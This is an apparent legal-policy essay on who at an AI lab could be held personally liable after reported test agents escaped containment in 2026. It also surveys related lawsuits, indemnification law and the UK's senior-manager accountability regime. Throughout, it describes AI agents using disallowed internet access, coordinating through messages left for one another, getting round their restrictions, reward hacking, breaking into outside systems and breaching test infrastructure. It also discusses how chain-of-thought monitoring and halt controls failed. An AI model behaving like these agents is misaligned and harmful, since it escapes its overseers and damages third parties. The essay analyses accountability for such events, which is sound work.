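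Courts could instead treat AI developers as professionals, like doctors and lawyers. Doctors are normally negligent only if they depart from established custom, and where custom is divided, they may follow a minority school. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better, because practices are changing quickly and a single standard of reasonable care would be hard to define. Experts would still have to testify about what the custom is, though a jury could condemn an obviously unacceptable practice without their help. Ramakrishnan lists others who suggest a professional standard, including the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who models hers on medicine.

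The choice between the ordinary and professional standards could decide a claim about the July test runs, which OpenAI ran without monitoring the agents' chains of thought. Under the ordinary standard, jurors could ask whether a careful evaluator would have insisted on monitoring. Under the professional standard, the evaluator could reply that evaluators at other labs didn't monitor chains of thought either, if that was true.

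The professional standard is a poor fit for harm to strangers. A patient chooses a doctor and, within limits, a school of medicine, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Medical custom also rests on long experience of what happens to patients, while AI custom comes from a handful of competing companies, which could lower the standard by all skipping the same precaution. Developers would lose little by being held to the ordinary standard instead, because it already excuses people for not using unproven techniques.

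### What careful practice looked like

Jurors need something to compare the defendant's conduct with. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat breaking a safety law as powerful evidence of negligence, and failing to follow industry safety standards or customs as strong evidence. AI has few such laws, standards or customs. Choi calls the early standards vague and notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its risk framework, acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". California's transparency act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the duty is the company's. A claimant could use a framework against an employee only if it gave that employee a task.

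A lab's internal rules are more useful because they can assign duties to particular people. American courts generally let jurors consider an employer's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, but don't treat those rules as decisive. If they were decisive, a company with strict rules would be worse off than a company with none. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI broke a written rule. OpenAI calls the internet access that a team noticed in May "disallowed", so some rule limited what the agents could do. It has not said whether any rule covered what the staff who noticed the access should do next.

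The best measure of reasonable care may be what the same company does elsewhere. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, so monitoring a hacking test the same way would not have required cutting-edge research. An evaluator who could have turned the monitoring on would struggle to argue that no reasonable colleague would have thought of it.

Victims may be unable to find out any of this, because the lab holds the records. Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer a developer's carelessness from the malfunction itself, for example when the model did something that would be a crime if a human had done it. But jurors could not use that inference to identify which employee was careless.

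A California case from 1944 is the closest precedent for making a lab's staff account for their actions when the injured person can't tell who caused the harm. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court let him require everyone who had been in charge of him to explain themselves. But a surgical team is a handful of people with one unconscious patient in their care. Applying the same rule to two hundred engineers would make nearly all of them answer for something they could not have affected.

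### The price of stopping a test

Learned Hand's formula can show what a breach would look like. Suppose an alert reaches an on-call responder during a test run of AI agents. Stopping the run would waste $200,000 of computing and staff time. If the agents escape, they could do $50 million of damage. These figures and the ones that follow are invented.

If the responder has good reason to put the chance of harm at 2%, the expected loss is

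0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

Suppose a responder must decide whether to stop a run. Stopping it would cost $200,000, and letting it continue could cause $50 million in damage. If the evidence supports a 2% chance of that damage, the expected loss is $1 million, five times the cost of stopping, so letting the run continue is careless. If the evidence supports a chance of only 0.1%, the expected loss is $50,000, a quarter of the cost of stopping, and letting the run continue is reasonable. The expected loss equals the cost of stopping when the chance is 0.4%. The run, the cost of stopping it and the eventual damage could be the same in both cases, so whether the responder was careless depends on what they could foresee.

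An alert raises the estimated chance of harm only if it is more common in runs that end in harm than in other runs. Suppose the chance was 0.1% before the alert. If this kind of alert is about twenty times as common in harmful runs, the chance rises to about 2% and the responder should stop the test. If it is equally common in both, the chance stays at 0.1%.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had evidence of network scanning, which any hacking test might produce, and of messages between agents, which should be much rarer. A claim against them would depend heavily on whether they knew the messages were unusual.

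Responders can also do something cheaper than stopping a run for good. Suppose a half-hour pause to question the evaluation team costs $5,000 and would expose the danger one time in five. Even at a 0.1% chance of harm, the pause is worth

0.2 × 0.001 × $50 million = $10,000

So a responder could be careless for not asking about the test, even if it was reasonable not to cancel it. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. It expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

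The formula also counts costs that the person deciding may not feel. The $200,000 falls on the responder's own employer, while the $50 million would fall mostly on strangers. A responder who thinks only about the schedule will therefore stop too few runs, and the employer's preference for this is no defence to a negligence claim.

### Judging the risk afterwards

A jury would know that the agents got out, and knowing an outcome changes how people judge its odds. In an experiment that Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, 24% of one group thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group got the same information about the risk beforehand, but also learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of this group, 57% found the city negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

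Hindsight bias is likely to be strong in a case about AI agents because they leave so much evidence. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of model runs, using monitoring it had improved with the incident in mind. It admitted that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some signals could have led to an earlier response. Jurors might read an agent's plan to get round its restrictions and wonder how anybody missed it, though no responder had seen it at the time. A fair trial would need a record of which alerts, messages and files each defendant had opened, and when.

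Arguing that the risk was clear only in hindsight is not a complete defence either. If someone received a precise warning before the accident, the jury can read that warning instead of imagining what the recipient knew.

### When more than one safeguard fails

The claimant must also show that the defendant's carelessness made a difference. This is easy to show when several safeguards could each have stopped the harm but all of them failed through carelessness. Suppose an intruder has to pass through three doors, and a different person forgot to lock each one. Locking any one of them would have prevented the break-in, so all three people helped to cause it, and none can deny that by pointing to the others' mistakes.

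The "but for" test fails when two safeguards work only as a pair. Suppose an evaluator leaves the monitoring off, and the responder on duty would have ignored any alert. Both were careless, but both escape liability under a strict "but for" test, because the evaluator can argue that an alert would have changed nothing and the responder can argue that no alert came. Alabama's highest court faced a similar problem in 1928 and ruled that a car rental company was not liable for bad brakes if the driver had never tried to use them.

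California's "substantial factor" test usually gives the same result as the "but for" test. Courts make an exception when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. That exception could matter for AI tests, because agents in separate runs reproduced the same technique for extracting files from Hugging Face during the attack. If two evaluators had each carelessly launched a run, and either run alone would have done the damage, neither could argue in defense that the other's run would have caused it anyway. A court might extend the exception to cover the silent alarm and the inattentive responder, but the Alabama ruling weighs against that.

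A claimant needs to show only that the failure more likely than not caused the harm, but even that can be difficult when a warning would have had to pass through many colleagues. Suppose the team that saw the message board in May failed to report it, and a report would have helped only if three people in turn had acted on it. If each had a 70% chance of acting, the report would have had a 34% chance of working, and a claim against the team would fail. At 80% each, the chance would have been 51%, and the claim could succeed. An employee who says nothing is therefore harder to sue in a lab that handles warnings badly.

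### The model's part in the chain

A defendant might argue that the model itself broke the chain of causation by doing something nobody expected. Choi finds this unpersuasive because a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. A California law passed in 2025 bars the simplest version of the argument. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault.

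The wording of the law is not limited to companies, so on its face it would also apply to an engineer. But an engineer has a better argument against liability than a company does, and the law leaves that argument open. Between a faulty training task in May and the break-in in July, other people chose how to train the model, what to test it on, which safeguards to leave off and whether to restart. Their later carelessness doesn't automatically excuse the engineer's earlier carelessness, especially if theirs was predictable. But the further back a decision lies, the more easily a court can call the harm too remote.

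### The case that nobody was negligent

The defence would first argue that the attack was novel. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". According to an article in Lawfare, the company's disclosure describes neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. The agents escaped through flaws in another company's software that no human had reported. Krook's account of the responsibility gap also supports the defence.

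Without a settled standard, each employee can also say they did what colleagues in the same job did. Layers of protection also give everyone a reason to rely on the other layers. The evaluator trusted the sandbox to contain the agents, the infrastructure team trusted the supplier's software, and the responders trusted that the people running the test knew what normal behaviour looked like.

The best part of this defence is that different employees knew different things. Even a court that pools employees' knowledge against their company must judge each employee on what that employee knew or should have known. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the message board did not run the July response.

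The claim that the accident was novel is the weakest part of the defense. Two years before the attack, van der Merwe and colleagues had used a very similar hypothetical accident to illustrate how tort law might apply to AI developers. In their example, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm exploits a flaw in the containment measures, escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. OpenAI had also been writing about reward hacking for a decade. It was foreseeable that a capable hacking agent might get out of a hacking test, even if no one could have predicted its exact route.

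### The case that somebody was

A claimant would look for a person who had a specific warning and the power to act on it. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes such warnings. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

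If the account is accurate, these emails are much better evidence than a general complaint. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Most large companies could produce complaints like that, and a manager couldn't tell from them which test to stop. The emails identified a particular gap, the monitoring of models under test, and that monitoring was missing for the July agents.

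The executive's reply to the warning also matters. An executive who looked into the concern and concluded that the sandbox was strong enough might have been wrong without being careless. But one who cited only the release date considered the burden of the precaution and left out the risk, when Hand's formula requires weighing both. The published account does not show whether anyone weighed the risk elsewhere.

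The clearest case of negligence would be an employee who ignored a written rule to stop or escalate. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

### Job by job

These judgements concern the kind of job and use only published facts. They also assume a harm that courts recognise.

A claim against someone who wrote a faulty training task would be very weak, because a reasonable author could hardly foresee that a spreadsheet exercise would help teach a model to break into computers. The claim would be stronger only if somebody had told the author that a batch of tasks was broken and the author had left it in use.

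The person who designs the rewards has less excuse for being surprised, because models have exploited badly designed scoring for years. But OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training. Causation is an even bigger problem, because a claimant would in effect have to retrain the model without a badly scored task to show that the task made the difference. This claim is weak too, unless the designer saw the misbehaviour grow during training and carried on. OpenAI measured that growth only after the attack.

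For the owner of the infrastructure, breach is easier to show than causation. OpenAI lists "least privilege", the principle of giving each user only the access they need, among the core fundamentals of security, and a credential shared by many workloads is hard to reconcile with that principle. Causation is harder to show because the agents later escaped without that credential, through previously unknown flaws. The owner would be in a much worse position if the agents had used a published flaw that the owner had known about for weeks and not fixed. On 19 July agents did use a recently disclosed weakness in the Linux operating system to take over a machine inside OpenAI, though this played no part in the earlier attack.

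The claim against an evaluator is of middling strength. Somebody chose to run agents for very long periods on extremely hard hacking tasks without monitoring their reasoning. After the attack, OpenAI ran experiments in which its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they worked under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Using these would have been an easy precaution, but nobody had measured its effect before July, and it might also have changed what the test measured. It matters most whether the evaluator chose these settings or inherited them. An evaluator who had asked for monitoring and been refused would have a good defence.

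The negligence claim against the on-call responders is middling at best, even though they had a specific sign of trouble and were near the controls. They gave advice about the run, and OpenAI has not said whether they could have stopped it. The company is now building tools to let responders halt evaluations "quickly and conclusively", which suggests that they had no reliable way to do so before. If they had neither clear authority to stop the run nor a working means of doing so, finding them negligent would put them in a "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for a failure they had little control over.

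Nobody approved the experimental model for release, so the nearest equivalent is whoever approved the restart of cyber testing on 7 July. That person could have prevented the attack by refusing. A negligence claim against them is strong if they knew that agents had been organising themselves on the server that had just failed. If they knew only that engineers had repaired a software flaw, the claim would have to be that they should have asked why the server failed. That claim might still succeed, because a careful person would probably have asked before restarting a hacking test two days after responders had discovered an intruder in control of the server.

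On the reported facts, the strongest claim would be against an executive who received the emails, had the power to require monitoring and refused to do so. The 1986 housing case supports a personal duty in that situation, at least for physical injury. But the newspaper account does not show which executives knew what, or what other advice they had. The claimant would also have to prove that the monitoring available in early 2026 would probably have caught the agents in time. OpenAI's test of its improved monitors does not show this. An executive who never saw the emails would be much harder to sue, because negligence law has no equivalent of the responsible-officer rule.

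### What the next defendant could foresee

After 2026, defendants will find it harder to argue that a harm was too novel to foresee. OpenAI has published a detailed account of how its agents escaped. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* mentions a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about a model that tried to breach the institute's own test systems to find the answers to an impossible task. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing. The problem is therefore not limited to one company's methods. An evaluator who now gives a capable agent an impossible hacking task and leaves it unmonitored can't plausibly call an escape unforeseeable.

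In Hand's terms, these incidents raise the probability that a reasonable person would assign to an escape. They do not help that person estimate the size of the loss, since the next agents to escape may reach a hospital or nothing at all. They also make only similar harms foreseeable. If a model quietly inserted errors into medical software, its developers could still argue that the 2026 incidents had not made such a different harm foreseeable.

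The standard of care will rise as labs tighten their own rules. American evidence law generally stops a claimant from using improvements made after an accident to prove that someone was careless before it, so OpenAI's 30-minute rule cannot count against the responders of June 2026. In a later accident, the rule would already be in force, and a responder who let a run continue past 30 minutes would have to explain why. They could have a good answer if the switch failed or a manager overruled them.

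Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Foreseeability is one reason for a lab to stay quiet, since each incident it publishes makes the next one harder for its staff to excuse. After OpenAI published its report, an evaluator at any other lab could also be expected to know that agents may leave one another messages on a package server.

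## Who is being sued over AI harm, and who would pay?

Nobody appears to have sued an AI company's evaluators, engineers or on-call responders by name over something a model did. The main cases name companies, and three of them also name a chief executive or founders. The table shows where the cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Filed | Defendants | Main claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
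| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | The chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders, Google | Negligence, defective product | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | OpenAI, Sam Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Negligence, defective product | No verdict reported |
| Florida v. OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, gross negligence, defective product, public nuisance | In state court; no ruling reported on the state's request for an injunction |
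| LASST v. OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Unfair competition | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits v. AI companies | 12 November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business | Unfair competition | No ruling reported |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Two OpenAI entities, "Does 1-100" | Public nuisance, unfair competition | No ruling reported |

### The suits over the July attack

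California accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how it tested its models and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with something the public shares, such as its safety. The state does not have to prove that any particular employee was careless. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants an injunction, the return of money OpenAI made from the conduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation.

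The California Attorney General calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claim about culture describes organisational fault. If the culture produced the attack, the staff who went along with it were doing roughly what the company wanted. The alleged policy breaches could help show individual fault, because particular people usually commit them.

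OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out, when every major lab faces the same problem. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the attack as the result of rare and unexpected events, since a lab should expect a problem that every lab faces.

The hundred "Does" are placeholders. Under California's rules of civil procedure, a plaintiff who doesn't know a defendant's name can use an invented one and substitute the real name later. The court then generally treats the claim against that defendant as if the plaintiff had made it on the original filing date, so the time limit for suing doesn't run out in the meantime. A Doe may be a company, a contractor or an employee. California lawyers add Does routinely, so the number doesn't mean the state suspects a hundred people. If the state learns from OpenAI's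 records who approved the restart of testing on 7 July, it could try to add that person to the suit.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, had sued OpenAI seven weeks earlier. The suit alleges that officers or employees caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. LASST presumably needs this allegation because the California computer-access law it accuses OpenAI of breaking covers knowing access, and a model's knowledge may not count.

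This makes the case harder than a negligence claim in one respect. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs, but nothing published shows that anyone suspected the agents would attack another company. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, wants the law to tie such harms to "a responsible human" or to a company, but the suit is only for an injunction.

LASST also helps represent the four nonprofits, whose *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes several of the companies' leaders but names none of them as defendants. For example, it quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs use such statements as evidence of what the companies knew. To sue Amodei, they would have had to show what he personally did wrong.

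Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of these three cases, and none of the plaintiffs is asking OpenAI to compensate it, so the cases do not raise the question of who would pay for the break-in. Another organisation may bring that question to court, because OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*.

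### Suing the chief executive

Florida went further than California and sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. It was the first state to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The case predates the July attack and concerns ChatGPT, which the state says encouraged suicide and violence and made teenagers dependent on it.

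The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into production and personally benefited from the results. Its most specific allegation is that OpenAI brought forward the May 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, cutting months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time. The state repeats this allegation in its gross negligence claim but leaves Altman out of its fraud claim.

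The allegation that Altman overruled staff would matter a great deal if Florida could prove it. To support it, the complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. That is evidence of haste, but it does not show who overruled whom. Florida would need emails, meeting notes or testimony from the people Altman allegedly refused.

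No court has decided whether Altman is liable. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one of the ten claims depended on a federal law about children's data. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned it to state court in September.

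On 28 September Florida asked the state court in Highlands County for an injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The injunction would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Two earlier cases brought by parents also named individuals. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had since hired both founders. The founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and the judge let Garcia gather evidence on that point. In January 2026 the founders and both companies agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether either founder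 had been careless, and the public doesn't know whether they paid anything.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The Raines also left places in the suit for ten unnamed employees, described as the executives, managers and engineers who took part in or authorised the decision to cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o. Of these cases, this one comes closest to suing the staff who make such decisions, and it identifies them by their part in the decision rather than by rank.

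In most of the newer suits over deaths, courts must first decide whether the company is liable at all. In three cases over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to rule that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the court agrees, product claims against individuals would probably fail too.

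### Taking part in the wrong

The Raines' description follows a general rule of American tort law. Officers and employees are personally liable for wrongs they commit, direct or knowingly authorise, even when they act for the company. They are not liable for other people's wrongs just because they are in charge.

The US Supreme Court explained the second half of this rule in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). A mixed-race couple alleged that a salesman at a small estate agency had stopped them from buying a house because of their race. They sued the salesman, the agency and its president, David Meyer, who they said also owned it. The Court held that the agency could be vicariously liable for the salesman, but that Meyer could not be vicariously liable merely as its officer or owner, because the salesman worked for the agency and not for him. It sent the case back for the lower courts to consider other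 grounds for holding Meyer liable.

Tort law therefore has no counterpart to the responsible-officer rule. Florida's appeals courts have likewise held that an officer must be personally at fault to be liable, and that general responsibility for running a business is not enough. California's unfair-competition law is similar. In 2002 an appeals court rejected a claim that Visa was responsible for illegal lottery offers from merchants who took its cards, because Visa neither took part in the offers nor controlled them.

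Florida's complaint makes both general and specific allegations against Altman. It alleges that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" OpenAI's conduct, which could describe almost any chief executive and would probably not be enough without more detail. It also alleges that he personally refused a request for more testing.

A junior employee's participation is easier to show than a senior one's, because junior employees do the work. The person who launched the July test runs certainly took part, so their best protection is that a court may not find the launch careless.

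### Who would actually pay

Suppose a model injures someone, and a court finds that an engineer's carelessness contributed to the injury and awards $3 million. The engineer and the company are both liable for the full amount, though the victim can collect it only once. Because of vicarious liability, the company will normally pay.

If the victim sued the engineer instead, the company would usually bear the cost under section 2802 of California's Labor Code, which requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs. Those losses can include the cost of defending a lawsuit and a judgment against the employee. The rule also covers losses from following unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An employer cannot make staff sign this protection away.

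A nearby section makes employees liable to their employer for a "culpable degree of negligence", so a company could try to recover money from a grossly careless engineer. Doing so would rarely be worth the trouble and would give the engineer a good reason to testify against the company.

Senior people have further protection under the company law of Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated. Section 145 of the state's General Corporation Law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and judgments in a suit by an outsider, as long as the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were acting in the company's interests, or at least not against them. Even a grossly careless decision can meet this test. The company can also pay the officer's lawyers during the case, if the officer promises to repay the money if it turns out that the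 company was not entitled to cover them.

The protection is weaker when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own area. An officer who fails to act on credible warnings can be liable without taking part in the wrongdoing (Bloomberg Government, *C-Suite’s Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards*, 2025). At an AI company, this could apply to an executive who deliberately ignored warnings about unmonitored tests.

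But the plaintiffs must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving negligence. Any money recovered would go to the company, not to the people the model harmed. Section 145 does not let a company pay such a judgment for its officer, since it would be paying itself.

Directors' and officers' insurance fills part of that gap. A typical policy has three parts, called Sides A, B and C. Side A pays for individuals when the company cannot or may not cover them, Side B reimburses the company when it does, and Side C covers some claims against the company itself. These policies often don't cover ordinary engineers. They also usually exclude claims for bodily injury, so they would be of little use in a case about a death, and the company would need other insurance.

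California's Insurance Code restricts insurance further by barring insurers from covering deliberate wrongdoing and from paying penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases that the Attorney General brings. If California wins its case, OpenAI will have to pay any such penalties itself.

The available evidence suggests that executives seldom pay from their own pockets. In 2006 the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner looked for cases in which outside directors of public companies had paid personally, and found 13 in about 25 years. Their study covered part-time directors, mostly in shareholder suits, so it is weaker evidence about a chief executive who made the disputed decision.

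All of this depends on the company staying solvent. A bankrupt lab could not honour its promise to cover its staff, and the victim would have more reason to pursue employees directly. The accidents that worry people most could bankrupt a lab. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An engineer with a house and some savings would then be exposed in theory, but their money would make no real difference to thousands of victims.

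### What suing a person achieves

Since the company usually pays, suing an individual too adds little to what a victim receives. It can have other benefits, and the most useful is probably that it makes an executive's testimony easier to get. Courts in California and Florida often protect top executives from being questioned under oath if they have no special knowledge of the dispute and other witnesses could answer. That protection is much less likely to apply when the case is about what the executive personally decided. Plaintiffs can question ordinary employees without suing them, so there is less reason to sue an engineer.

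Naming an individual also puts pressure on the company to settle. The company might do better by blaming the executive, and the executive by showing that the board approved everything, so they may need separate lawyers. Altman also has his reputation to consider, and an accusation can damage it whether or not it is true.

An injunction against a named person can also outlast their job. A court order against OpenAI binds its officers while they work there, but an order against Altman himself could still bind him if he left to start another company, depending on how the judge worded it.

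Lawsuits against individuals do not reliably show who was at fault. Plaintiffs choose defendants partly for their fame, money and usefulness as witnesses, and most cases settle before a court makes any finding. Garcia's case lasted more than a year and ended without a judgment on what either founder had done.

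## Does it help to name responsible people in advance?

Banks, drug makers and testing laboratories in many countries must name a responsible person before any harm occurs and write down that person's duties. Investigators then don't have to search for who was responsible, a search that failed at General Motors, where committees had shared the decisions. It is harder to tell whether naming people prevents accidents, and most of the evidence comes from British banks.

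### One name for each duty

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA supervises whether banks and insurers are financially sound, and the FCA supervises how firms treat customers.

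The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. Anyone taking one of the most senior posts needs a regulator's approval and a statement of their responsibilities. The firm also draws up a map of its management structure. The law lecturer Eleanore Hickman counts 21 responsibilities that the regime prescribes, such as outsourcing and the firm's arrangements for whistleblowers, and the firm should give each one to a single individual. Below the senior posts, the firm itself must certify every year that staff in risky jobs are fit to do them.

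To hold a manager liable when the firm breaks a rule, the regulator must show that the manager was responsible for the activity and did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The government first planned to presume managers responsible unless they proved otherwise, but according to an article on Mondaq, ministers dropped the idea before the regime began. The regime is therefore more lenient than the responsible-officer rule, which, read strictly, requires only that the officer had the power to prevent the violation.

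"Reasonable steps" is as vague as "reasonable care". For its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, the FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms, at trade associations and at the regulators. Many senior managers were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted more guidance. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation and that managers should do what they reasonably can to prevent misconduct.

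### The computer migration at TSB

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately, affecting every branch and a large share of the bank's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and in 2022 two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules. The main supplier for the migration belonged to the same Spanish banking group as TSB, and Abarca assured TSB's board that the supplier was ready. The PRA found that he had not made sure that the bank kept reassessing the supplier's ability to do the work, or that it had enough evidence of the supplier's readiness. It also found that he had given too little thought to whether to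 investigate further before reassuring the board. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. The law firm Macfarlanes knew of no earlier fine for an individual's conduct under the regime.

The PRA had a written duty, an assurance and a gap in the evidence behind the assurance, so it did not need to find out who had written faulty code or prove that a more careful officer would have saved the migration. This is close to the finding against the engineer of record in the Hyatt case. The equivalent at an AI company would be an executive who, without having anyone test a supplier's software, assures the board that it will keep agents off the internet.

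The case also shows the regime's limits. The fine came five years after the failure, and the bank's own fine was about 600 times larger. In 2019 an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May criticised TSB's board for not challenging the migration plan enough, yet Abarca appears to be the only individual the regulators fined. Because he settled, no tribunal examined what would have counted as reasonable steps in his position.

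### What the evaluations found

The PRA's own evaluation of the regime is favourable. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms, and about 120 replied. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In a separate survey in 2019, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

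In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, written for a professional body, Reid objected that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned. This objection is weak, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500. The bigger problem is that managers were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules. The PRA advised caution for this reason and pointed to a survey of bank employees by the independent Banking Standards Board. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But by then this survey covered a wider range of staff, and there was no comparison group outside the regime.

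The PRA's records are more ambiguous. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, across around 7,850 senior posts. Either senior managers almost never misbehave or firms rarely report them. The PRA had also never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, though some firms withdrew applications before a decision. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the data did not show that the regime had increased such cuts.

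Independent researchers have relied on interviews. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports that managers document their decisions better and, according to several interviewees, make them more conscientiously. Some interviewees also described defensive behaviour, and they disagreed about whether the small number of penalties meant the regime had failed. The journal version, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), adds that all the interviewees seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but their views on culture conflicted.

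Kokkinis and Keller interviewed 29 people, mostly current and former finance managers, for *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads* (2026). Nearly all of them described power as concentrated in chief executives and, to a lesser extent, in senior management teams and the people who earned the most for the firm. Independent directors seldom challenged executives. The interviews took place between 2022 and 2023, at least six years after the regime reached the banks, so naming the responsible people had evidently not changed who could overrule whom.

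Together, the studies give good evidence that naming people clarifies who does what, but much weaker evidence that it changes how they behave. None of them measured whether banks had fewer failures.

Britain is now cutting the regime back. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that, in a consultation with 58 responses, many firms regarded the annual certificates for staff below the top level as a costly formality, while a small minority thought they supported accountability at that level. In October the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, though senior managers would keep their personal duties. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year but accepts that less oversight could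 raise risk. Because the government's aim is economic growth, the cuts do not prove that certification was useless, but they do suggest that naming a few people at the top is cheaper and easier to defend than certifying everyone below them.

### Signing for a batch, signing for a study

Since the 1970s, European medicines law has required drug manufacturers to have at least one named Qualified Person, usually someone with a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' experience in checking the quality of medicines. The company may not sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified in a register that it was made and checked according to the law and the drug's licence. The company must give Qualified Persons the facilities they need, and authorities can suspend those who fail in this duty.

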